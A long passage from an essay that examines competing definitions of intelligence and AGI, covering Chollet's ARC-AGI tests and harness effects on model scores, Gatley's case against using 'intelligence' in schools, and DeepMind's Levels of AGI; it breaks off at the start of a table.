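The best-known objection to any behavioural account comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that looks up its responses in a table containing a sensible reply to every possible input. It would behave like a person, but Block thought it obvious that it would not be intelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that he isn't offering a strict definition. His four features are like the symptoms of an illness, which doctors can rely on even though they occasionally mislead. This reply is reasonable for most of science but weaker for AI research, because a language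 model can reproduce answers from its training data, and an observer often can't tell from the answer alone whether the model worked it out.

### A person, a pigeon and a language model

A healthy adult easily passes Coelho Mollo's behavioural test of intelligence. For example, someone visiting a foreign city finds another way to the station when a street is closed, and remembers it the next day. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, so they show little behaviour. For them, Coelho Mollo would rely on other evidence, such as the fact that human beings typically behave intelligently.

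*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng 2025) cites an experiment in which homing pigeons learned, after 15 to 30 days of training, to classify slides of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95% accuracy. On Coelho Mollo's account, the accuracy matters less than how the pigeons acquired it. Their learning shows that they can adapt, but not that their abilities are general, because reading slides is only one kind of task. To assess generality, a researcher would have to look at the rest of a pigeon's life, for instance at whether it can find food in an unfamiliar place or get home when a landmark has gone. Pigeons probably count as intelligent on this account, though to a lower degree than people.

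Coelho Mollo's paper appeared six months before ChatGPT, but his four features are easy to apply to a language model. A system that can discuss tax law and write a sonnet is general. Its flexibility is more doubtful. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems can solve research-level problems in mathematics and still claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, so whether they are flexible depends on what counts as "often enough". A model answering a question may be serving only the user's goals. It is easier to credit the model with a goal of its own when it works on a task for hours and changes its plan after a failure.

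Whether the model is adaptive depends on what we count as the system. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal settings before they release it, so the model itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It does respond to what has happened within a conversation, and software around it can save notes for the next one, so the model and its notes together can adapt between conversations. Coelho Mollo's account applies to "systems" and leaves open where a system ends.

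### Similar requirements, different concepts

A list of requirements narrows the choice of concept but doesn't determine it. Ng's three requirements overlap with Coelho Mollo's. A definition should allow tests of observable output, separate intelligent systems from others by measurement, and apply to humans, machines and nature without a human bias. But Ng arrives at a quite different concept, defining intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it. By this definition, an image generator whose pictures judges can't tell from real Studio Ghibli frames is intelligent about that style, and the pigeons are intelligent about cancer slides whatever else they can do. A system that relies on memorised answers or can no longer learn anything can also qualify.

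The concepts diverge because Ng ties intelligence to a particular task, whereas Coelho Mollo requires breadth. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, by Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, starts instead from living things, which have to control their behaviour in a changing environment with limited information. They make accurate prediction central and see a tension in applying this to language models, which predict well in the abstract but are poor at transferring knowledge to new contexts. Ng's concept might suit a scientist rating a single skill, and that of Poth and colleagues might suit one studying how organisms survive.

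### Chollet's diagnosis

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that AI researchers were wrong to measure progress by a machine's skill at a chosen task. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, explains that developers can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. The system's score then doesn't show how well it copes with anything new. Similarly, a student who has memorised last year's exam may get full marks if the teacher reuses the questions, but the marks reveal little about how quickly the student learns.

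Chollet therefore treats intelligence as the process that produces skill. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. The scope is the range of tasks used to measure the system. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, whether from evolution or a programmer. Experience is the information it picks up while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from what the system met during learning, and it is high when the best solution to the practice examples would fail on the test.

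Chollet states this formally using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The main idea is to take the skill a system reached, give more credit if the test was unlike the practice, and divide by what the system needed to get there.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, is sympathetic but cautious. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that this efficiency is at least a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet may have captured part of the everyday concept or changed the subject, but researchers can study skill-acquisition efficiency in either case.

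### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each solve 80 out of 100 puzzles. The numbers below are invented, and the formula is much simpler than Chollet's but uses the same parts. Priors and experience are in arbitrary units of information, and a difficulty of 1 means the test was very unlike the practice.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 80 | 80 |
| Priors | 100 | 100 |
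| Experience | 900 | 100 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intelligence on puzzles | 0.5 × 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 | 1 × 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4 |

System A practised on many puzzles, most of them similar to the ones in the test, while System B practised on only a few, which were less similar. An ordinary test gives them equal scores, but on this measure B is ten times as intelligent.

This changes if we widen the scope to, say, ten kinds of task, including puzzles, cooking and navigation. System A gets 0.04 on each, so its average is 0.04. System B gets 0.4 on one and can't learn the other nine, so its average is also 0.04. The two systems are now equally intelligent, although neither has changed. Scope is a hidden parameter that somebody has to set, like those Aguilera Briones found in definitions of AGI.

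ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Coelho Mollo would object that this definition isn't species-neutral. That's true, but ARC Prize wants to measure how far machines are from human learning rather than compare species, and a human standard is hard to avoid for that purpose.

Real systems with equal scores can differ as much as these two. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt Chollet's test, found some with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. But the survey measured efficiency by cost, and money spent on computing is only a rough substitute for priors and experience. A closer match comes from Cognizant, which reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a small model, trained from scratch only on puzzles of Chollet's kind, performed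 about as well as language models with thousands of times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It used far less experience than its rivals, but its designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the puzzles, which is a prior, and it can't do anything except these puzzles. Under Chollet's concept, a researcher could reasonably rank it above or below the large models, depending on the scope of tasks considered.

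### From coloured grids to games

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure intelligence as he had defined it. Its tests are now called ARC-AGI, so anyone who quotes a score also spreads his idea of AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

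ARC's design follows the parts of the definition. Its puzzles rely only on knowledge close to what humans seem to be born with, which keeps priors roughly equal for people and machines. Each puzzle gives only two to six examples, which limits experience, and uses a new rule, which keeps generalization difficulty high. But ARC doesn't measure how many similar puzzles a developer has used in training, and its early versions scored correct answers without dividing by priors and experience.

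After some developers beat the first version partly by using huge amounts of computing, Chollet and his colleagues made ARC-AGI-2 harder to beat that way. In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on it. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24% on the private test set. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, and later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

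This result was awkward for anyone who had treated the low scores as evidence of a permanent limit. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that March, argues that neural networks have no built-in tendency to systematically combine what they know, and that this would predict their "persistent difficulty" with ARC. A defender could reply that later models succeeded only because developers added special techniques, which the paper regards as patches on an unsuitable design. That may be true, but if the earlier failures supported the theory, the later successes must count against it to some degree.

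ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the grids with simple games. Players get no rules or stated aim, so they have to explore, form an idea of how the game works, decide on a goal, and then plan. This partly answers Aguilera Briones's complaint that Chollet's definition leaves open whether doing well on request is enough or whether a system must also set its own goals.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the benchmark is scored. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number a machine needed and squares the result. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and a machine that beats it gets no bonus. This comes much closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers, because each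 action gives the player more experience of the game. But the score doesn't count thinking, so a system that computes for an hour before every move gets the same score as one that moves immediately, if both take the same number of actions.

Humans solved all 135 games. At launch the best AI model scored 0.37%.

### The harness

Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 30.2% for Opus 5 later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra played the same games both times but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game state, sends its moves to the game and controls what it can remember.

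According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A useful comparison is a chess player who loses all memory after every move and has to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long, which AI developers call compaction. ARC Prize also ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much computing the model does before it answers:

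| | Medium effort | High effort | Extra high effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Standard harness | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Score, Provider Adapter | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Cost, Standard harness | $48,090 | $40,705 | $37,317 | $26,098 |
| Cost, Provider Adapter | $19,285 | $18,817 | $18,147 | $17,332 |

Effort makes a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. This is plausibly because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work things out again on each move, and does this better with more effort. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

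OpenAI had complained about this before Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3%, about five times its official 7.8%. OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

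The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by distinguishing harnesses that contain knowledge about the test from general settings that any customer can use. He rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. His own definition supports this distinction, because a harness with built-in strategies gives the system extra priors that came from people. With a harness that people had written for one game, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning, by contrast, gives a system no information about the game beyond what it has found out by playing.

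Which number is right depends on the comparison being made. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison between those two models is 62.7% against 7.8%. But for judging whether a machine can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, 99.9% seems closer to the truth, because the human players were allowed to remember what they had done. Chollet's definition doesn't settle which of Astra's figures to use because, like Coelho Mollo's, it applies to a "system" without specifying whether the memory is part of it.

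### What a passed test shows

The 99.9% score could mean that Chollet's concept succeeded or that his test was too easy, and there is some support for the first reading. In March 2026, models that could already write software and pass professional exams scored below 1% on games that people solve without instructions. Measures of skill gave little warning of this weakness, which researchers found by using a concept that separates skill from learning. Astra also seems to have succeeded in roughly the way the concept suggests it should. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

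However, a good score is evidence about Astra, and it supports the concept only if systems that do well on ARC also learn other things quickly. The evidence for that is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this fits a model that has trained on similar games, although his results can't show what Anthropic trained it on. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have had much relevant experience that no score takes into account. In the invented calculation, that would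 be like giving System A credit for the 100 units of experience that System B had.

The Cognizant model's results support the same conclusion. It solved about 76% of the puzzles in a public set from ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2, which has puzzles of the same general kind. Aguilera Briones warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that seems to be what it measured, at least in this case.

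A newer test resembles ARC in its method but has very different content. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on a November 2026 trial in which nine language models controlled a simulated robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and then faced an unfamiliar room. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. These results seem to count against the idea that Astra learns any skill as efficiently as a person, but the robot's controls may be partly responsible. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised the number of successes from five to ten out of ten attempts with the same model. This again raises the question of what counts as part of the system.

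ARC Prize said of Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments. ARC Prize describes the series as an attempt to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it expects to replace each version once machines have caught up. Chollet's definition has stayed the same while the tests have changed, although a critic might see the series as Tesler's quip turned into a research programme, with a new standard whenever a machine meets the old one. If people eventually can't find anything that humans learn more efficiently than machines do, ARC Prize will have to accept that the gap has closed, whereas someone who calls AI "whatever hasn't been done yet" would never have to accept this.

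I therefore think Astra's score has made ARC-AGI-3 much less useful for comparing the best models, but is little evidence for or against the concept. A better test of the concept would be to have several models learn the same new skill, chosen after their training had finished, and check whether their ARC scores predicted how much practice they needed.

### Useful to whom?

Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition of William James and Charles Peirce judge an idea by its consequences. In their view, intelligence need not have an essence for researchers to discover, but some ways of thinking about it are more useful than others. Some AI researchers now judge definitions of intelligence by whether they suggest tests, reveal how systems fail, predict what systems will do, or help engineers design better systems, rather than by whether they are correct.

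Chollet's concept does well on most of these. It has produced three generations of tests, and the tests provide more than a score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, compares two models that did very badly. Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on a confident but wrong theory of a game. GPT-5.5 sometimes found the right idea, as when it identified that one game worked like a mirror, but it kept considering other possibilities, such as Tetris or Pong, and never settled on one. An engineer would try to fix these two problems in different ways. The concept has done less well at prediction, given the results on Witness. Coelho Mollo's account has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It suggests things to look for in a crow or a chatbot but yields no score, so engineers would get little from it. Still, a biologist and an engineer could both use it without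 adopting each other's methods.

A definition is useful only relative to what someone is trying to do, which is a problem for the pragmatist view. Nguyen describes how early AI researchers, who had no shared definition of intelligence, worked on reasoning, problem-solving or language and mostly judged progress within their own research programmes. Concepts also affect what counts as evidence. A researcher who adopts Chollet's definition will build tests of efficient learning, see models improve on them, and conclude that the definition was fruitful. Someone who adopts Ng's will measure how well machines imitate examples, and will probably be just as satisfied. Nguyen compares such definitions to lenses that bring out different aspects of a system, and thinks debates would be clearer if each aspect had its own term. This different-word engineering would make disagreements more precise but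 wouldn't end them.

I don't think this objection defeats the pragmatist view, since Haslanger's method also starts from a purpose and requires the inquirer to defend it. But it does mean that "this definition is useful" is an incomplete claim, and that a programme's success on its own tests is weak evidence for its concept. Stronger evidence would come from people outside the programme. For example, engineers who want a robot to do laundry don't care about coloured grids, but they would like to know in advance which model will need the least practice. If ARC scores predicted this, Chollet's concept would be useful to people who never accepted his definition.

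## Judging "intelligence" by its effects in schools

Coelho Mollo and Chollet redesigned "intelligence" to help researchers. Jane Gatley, a philosopher of education at Swansea University who used to teach in English schools, asks whether the concept helps pupils. In *Education without intelligence* (2025), she concludes that schools should stop using it. She follows Haslanger's ameliorative method from the concept's purpose through to a verdict, and tries several revisions before rejecting the concept.

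### What schools use the concept for

One of Gatley's schools gave new pupils MidYIS, a computer-based test of vocabulary, mathematics and non-verbal reasoning. In *Secondary assessments*, its publisher, Cambridge Insight, describes the test as independent of any curriculum. Another school used estimates from FFT, an organisation that analyses school data. Both schools turned the results into predicted grades for the national exams. Teachers gave pupils these grades as targets, and schools judged teachers by whether their pupils beat them. After a later round of testing, the schools sent predicted grades to universities. In the United States, many colleges use the SAT, an admissions test that Gatley considers close to an intelligence test.

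Gatley sorts these uses into two functions, support and selection. Support means finding out which pupils need extra help or harder work. Selection means deciding who gets a scarce place, for example at a university or at one of England's grammar schools, which choose pupils by an exam at about 11. She regards both as legitimate, since teachers have to know who needs help and universities can't admit everyone. She asks whether "intelligence" is a good tool for them. She means IQ, which she describes as a general, inherited and fairly stable ability.

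### How much harm is too much?

Gatley judges an educational concept by whether it is good for the person being educated and whether it is good for society. In *Ameliorating educational concepts and the value of analytic philosophy of education* (2022), she also required a concept to give teachers practical guidance, and said that benefits to individuals and to society have to be weighed against each other. Her 2025 standard is much stricter, because it counts a concept as defective if it fails either test. Some pupils always miss out when schools allocate scarce places, so no concept used for selection could pass if one pupil's disappointment counted as failure.

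Gatley's comparison with medicine, which she borrows from the education researcher Yong Zhao, gives a more workable standard. Zhao says that teaching programmes, like drugs, can harm as well as help. Doctors accept a drug's side effects if the illness is worse and no gentler drug works. By this standard, Gatley has to show that the harms of "intelligence" outweigh its benefits, or that another concept would serve the same purpose with less harm.

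### The harms

Her most serious evidence is historical. In the early twentieth century, the American psychologist Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to classify 3% of the population as "feebleminded", and argued for keeping such children apart from society and sterilising them. Thirty-three states passed laws allowing sterilisation, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people in mental institutions.

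Gatley argues that a low score damages the self-esteem of today's pupils and closes off opportunities for them. On self-esteem, she quotes Elaine Castles, whose clients found it devastating to be labelled not smart. This is believable, but Castles was describing people who had come to her for help, and Gatley gives no figure for how much a low score or target affects an ordinary pupil's confidence or later results.

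Tests can harm society by making inherited advantage look like merit. Gatley cites a North Carolina report in which, after adjustment for other factors, Black students' predicted SAT scores were 104 points below white students' and Asian students' were 72 points above them. She also describes a 1979 study in which Robert Serpell gave English and Zambian children the same task in different materials. The English children did better with pen and paper, the Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to handling, and the two groups did equally well with clay.

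Serpell's study is good evidence that a test can be unfair, but it doesn't count against the concept of intelligence in the same way, because saying that the pen-and-paper test underrated the Zambian children implies that they had an ability the test missed. The North Carolina figures are harder to interpret, because the gap could come from unequal schooling, a biased test or both.

Gatley also doubts that IQ is a good way to identify children who would benefit from extra help. Swedish schools once used it to choose children for remedial classes and found that they had to look at each child's circumstances as well. Dyslexic children benefit from extra help too, but dyslexia doesn't correlate with intelligence.

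### Three attempts at repair

Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, offers a gentler concept, which he believes is the one people ordinarily use. He defines intelligence as an aptitude for activities that depend heavily on producing, judging and applying theories, including plans, arguments and stories. Aptitude is how easily someone learns, as distinct from competence, which is what she can already do. A child's first attempts at calculus can show great aptitude before she properly understands it. Hand concludes that intelligence tests can't measure intelligence, because a single test records what a pupil can do, not how easily she learned it.

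Teachers can judge aptitude because they watch pupils learn over a long period. Hand thinks these judgements help them set the pace of lessons and notice when something is wrong. If a quick learner can't grasp a new idea, the teacher may have explained it badly, or the pupil may have problems at home. Gatley accepts that Hand's concept is less harmful than IQ, since it involves no scores and he doesn't intend it for selection. She still rejects it because teachers' prejudices would affect which pupils they called intelligent.

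In *The concept of intelligence*, a reply to Hand's paper, Gingell (2007) disputes Hand's account of the ordinary concept, denying that aptitude is the best way to explain it. This matters less to an ameliorative inquirer, since teachers could find Hand's concept useful even if it wasn't what people had meant.

The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed several intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily intelligence. Replacing one intelligence with several seems kinder, because more children could be intelligent at something, but many would get several low labels instead of one. Gatley cites a 2006 study by Visser, Ashton and Vernon, which found that most of Gardner's intelligences correlate closely with general intelligence. The exceptions were musical and bodily ability, which most schools and employers value less.

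The philosopher Catherine Malabou goes furthest, treating intelligence as a process that never ends and that belongs to a community, not an individual, so nobody can have a low score. Gatley agrees that this removes the harm, but it also removes the concept's usefulness, because a teacher can't use a community's intelligence to decide which child needs help with reading.

Gatley doesn't consider a simpler repair, which is to keep intelligence as a trait of individuals but drop the idea that it is fixed. Hand already does this, since he says the definition of intelligence should leave open whether it is innate or fixed. Similarly, Steve Strand of nferNelson, which developed a widely used cognitive abilities test, told Tes, a British education magazine, that such tests don't measure "fixed potential" and that good teaching can change the scores. Gatley could reply that pupils will hear "intelligence"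 as something fixed whatever the publisher tells them. She may well be right, but finding out would require asking pupils.

### Competence instead

Gatley's own proposal draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in his account of intelligence that a boxer shows his cleverness in how he fights, not in any theorising beforehand. Gatley does not change the meaning of "intelligence" but proposes using competence in its place for both purposes. Competence here means how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. Universities would choose people who are good at what the course requires, and teachers would help pupils with whatever they can't yet do.

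Gatley's example is a pupil who wants to study medicine. If an intelligence test predicts low grades, a teacher can only advise her to aim lower. If she has done badly in a science test, they can look at what went wrong, arrange some help or discuss other courses. The second conversation is clearly better, but Gatley has changed the information as well as the concept, since a science test shows more about the pupil's chemistry than a general test does. The comparison would be fairer if both teachers had the same marks and only one of them talked about intelligence.

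### The concept or the practice?

Gatley's experience with FFT suggests that schools can do similar harm without the concept. FFT Education Datalab's *A quick overview of FFT estimates for secondary schools* (2022) explains that the estimates come from the past grades of pupils with the same gender, month of birth and earlier results. For many years, FFT used only results from the end of primary school, in reading, writing, grammar and mathematics. It has since added a version based on a cognitive test, partly because the government cancelled the primary tests in 2020 and 2021. So a pupil's discouraging FFT target could have come from measures of competence.

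FFT also warns schools not to treat an estimate as a prediction. An estimate is the midpoint of a range of likely grades, and some groups of pupils tend to get lower grades than their estimates. Giving a twelve-year-old an estimate as a personal target is a poor choice, regardless of what the number measures.

In the history of sterilisation, by contrast, the concept of intelligence itself caused much of the harm. Nobody would sterilise people for failing a test unless they believed the test measured a trait that parents pass on to their children. This history is strong evidence against a concept of intelligence that includes heredity, but much weaker evidence against one that doesn't.

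Dropping the word might not get rid of the concept either. Cambridge Insight's *Cambridge Secondary Insight baseline*, an advertisement for a test offered to schools in September 2026, promises a measure of each student's "aptitude for learning" and potential for exam success. Schools have mostly stopped calling pupils stupid, as Gatley points out, but many still have bottom sets.

### What the tests predict

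Defenders of intelligence testing point out that few things predict school results as well as intelligence tests do. Deary, Strand and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from a cognitive test at 11 to their GCSEs, the national exams at 16. General intelligence and overall GCSE performance had a correlation of 0.81, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of this is 0.66, so about two-thirds of the variation in exam performance was associated with variation in intelligence five years earlier. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, find it hard to imagine stronger evidence of a general relationship.

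Other estimates are lower. Roth (2015) combined 240 samples with 105,185 people and found a corrected correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades, which accounts for about 29% of the differences in grades. One reason for the gap is that Deary and colleagues used statistical methods to estimate the abilities underlying both sets of tests, which removes much of the random error. Detterman (2016) claims that students' own characteristics account for as much as 90% of the variation in educational outcomes in developed economies, and that general ability accounts for 50% to 80% of that share, or 45% to 72% of the total. The upper figure is higher than even the result of Deary and colleagues would support.

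These figures answer anyone who thinks that the tests measure nothing relevant to school, but Gatley's claim is that competence would do the job just as well. To test this, we can compare how well an intelligence test and ordinary school results at 11 predict the same GCSEs:

| Correlation with GCSE results | Mathematics | Art |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test at 11 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| School results at 11 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |

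The top row converts the shares of variance that Deary and colleagues report, 58.6% for mathematics and 18.1% for art and design, into correlations. The bottom row gives FFT's figures, which combine art and drama. The comparison is rough, because the pupils sat their exams in different years and the methods differ. Still, school results seem to predict at least as well as the intelligence test, which supports Gatley's view that schools would lose little by giving it up.

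### Would competence scores do the same harm?

The same figures are a problem for the other half of her argument. If school results predict much the same grades as an intelligence test, they will probably put many of the same pupils at the bottom. The less schools lose by switching, the less of the harm from sorting pupils they are likely to prevent.

Competence scores also reflect social differences. The Department for Education's *'Attainment by pupil characteristics' from 'Key stage 2 attainment'* gives figures for the end of primary school in England. Among pupils of Indian background, 60% of those eligible for free school meals, a sign of low family income, reached the expected standard, compared with 74% of those not known to be eligible. For pupils of Pakistani background, the figures were 53% and 62%. Among Chinese pupils, however, those eligible did slightly better, at 71% against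 69%.

Attainment data can also lower expectations of poor children more directly. The DCSF, then the government department for England's schools, used a statistical model that predicted lower exam scores for pupils who were deprived or in care than for other pupils with the same earlier results. This made comparisons fairer to schools with many such pupils. FFT leaves out family circumstances, so it doesn't lower its estimates for poor pupils, but this may make schools with many of them look worse.

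Competence scores can also be unreliable for individuals. Doyle (2005) compared children's national test results at the end of primary school with their results on similar test papers in their first year of secondary school, and questioned whether the national tests were reliable enough to guide the teaching of individual children.

Competence still has one clear advantage. A pupil who learns that she can't yet add fractions knows what to work on, while one who learns that her general ability is below average doesn't. This is a good reason to use competence when deciding what support pupils need, but it is less help to a pupil who has missed a university place by a few marks.

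### Fair selection

Another defence of intelligence tests is that they find able children whom adults overlook. *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students* (Card and Giuliano, 2015) studied this in one of the largest school districts in the United States. According to NBER's summary of the work, *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015), until 2005 the district considered children for its gifted programme only if parents or teachers recommended them, and then used IQ scores to help choose among them. When the district later screened all pupils without changing the standard for entry, the share of poor and minority pupils on the programme rose sharply. Parents and teachers had been under-referring Black and Hispanic children, poorer children, those still learning English, and girls.

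TEMPO's *Universal Screening for Gifted Education*, an article for teachers of gifted children, reports that participation among under-represented groups rose by 180%. It also reports that pupils found by screening made academic gains comparable to those of pupils whom adults had recommended.

This finding supports Gatley's objection to Hand, since teachers' impressions seem to be biased. But it also counts against her, because in discussing support she recommends a "more holistic judgement from people who know a child" over an IQ test. In this district, people who knew the children passed over many of those she most wants to protect. She could answer that a competence test given to everyone would have found them too. Card and Giuliano compared universal screening with recommendations, so their results don't show whether it would. A competence test might be more likely to miss a seven-year-old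 who is still learning English, since the child could do badly in reading but well on a puzzle without words.

The defence is weaker for some tests that schools use, because a high correlation for one well-studied test doesn't show that another is any good. *How valid are 11-plus tests?*, a study of the exam that decides entry to grammar schools in Kent, describes evidence for the validity of such exams as scarce, and covers fewer than 200 pupils from one primary school. *CEM Middle Years Information System (MidYIS)*, an entry in the test database of the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, lists no validity or reliability measures as available for MidYIS.

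### A verdict for one setting

Gatley limits her conclusion to education. She notes that people also use "intelligence" to compare chimpanzees with cows and to choose employees, but makes no claim about those uses. Her reasons wouldn't easily apply to Coelho Mollo's concept, because test scores don't affect the confidence of animals such as crows. Someone could therefore accept both that schools should drop the word and that researchers should repair the concept.

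A single judgment about "intelligence" may not fit all of education. The case for dropping the word is strongest where teachers talk to pupils and set targets, since it adds little to what teachers already know from school results and may discourage some children. The case is weaker for a district that wants to find able children whom nobody has recommended. It doesn't apply to researchers who study schools, some of whom use intelligence tests to show that schools treat children unfairly. Without the concept, they would find it harder to show that able children from poor families were missing out.

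The settings aren't separate, though. A parent may read that intelligence at 11 predicts exam results and ask a teacher how intelligent her son is. A careful definition in a psychology journal won't determine what she or her son takes the answer to mean.

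## Redesigning "AGI" so that claims can be settled

Teachers can stop calling pupils intelligent and talk about what they know instead, but someone who has to rule on a claim to have built AGI can't drop the term, because it is part of the claim. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced on 6 September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". More evidence about Astra wouldn't have settled the claim, because Huang hadn't said what would count as AGI.

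Someone who designs a definition for adjudication, so that independent judges can settle such claims, has to make several choices.

### The designer's choices

The most basic choice is what to measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at paid work, Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, and others measure either success at a range of tasks or a set of separate mental abilities.

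The designer also has to decide how broad the system must be and who lists the tasks. A list fixed in advance stops a company from choosing the tasks that suit its system. But the list may leave out something important, and developers who have seen it can train their systems for those tasks.

A definition of AGI also needs a reference class, the people an AI is compared with. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, one of which requires an AI to beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. Most designers require less, and a system can qualify when compared with average adults but not with professionals. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers don't hire randomly selected people for most jobs, which is a reason to compare a system with people who have the relevant skill.

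It is easy to leave autonomy out of a definition of AGI. A chatbot may answer hard questions when asked but never raise one itself, and a definition can treat this as disqualifying, irrelevant, or a matter of degree. If the definition doesn't cover autonomy, two judges can watch the same performance and disagree about whether it counts.

Finally, somebody may want to change the threshold later. This can be reasonable, for instance if the test questions have leaked, but it is suspicious if they already know the results. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave Microsoft certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived. Aguilera Briones recounts from public reports that OpenAI could at first decide alone whether it had. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel to check any such announcement, and in April 2026 they agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological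 milestones.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" replaces the single threshold with a ladder. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier formulations. These ranged from the Turing test to a proposal by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. From these they drew six principles for a definition of AGI:

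- Capabilities, not processes. What matters is what a system can do, so it doesn't have to think as humans do, be conscious or have feelings.
- Generality and performance. A system has to do many things and do them well. Writing code on every subject isn't enough if the code often fails.
- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but it can be AGI without them.
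- Potential, not deployment. A system that could do the tasks qualifies even if the law, or public opinion, keeps anyone from using it.
- Ecological validity. The tests should resemble things people value in real life, including things that are hard to score automatically.
- A path, not a single endpoint. The model here is the standard set of levels for self-driving cars, which lets regulators and manufacturers discuss partial automation.

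Two of these principles, judging a system by its potential and using tests that resemble real use, can conflict. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was potentially an expert, since its pictures were better than most people could draw. In practice it might be only competent, because most users didn't know how to write instructions that brought out its best work.

The levels themselves cross performance with generality:

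| Performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
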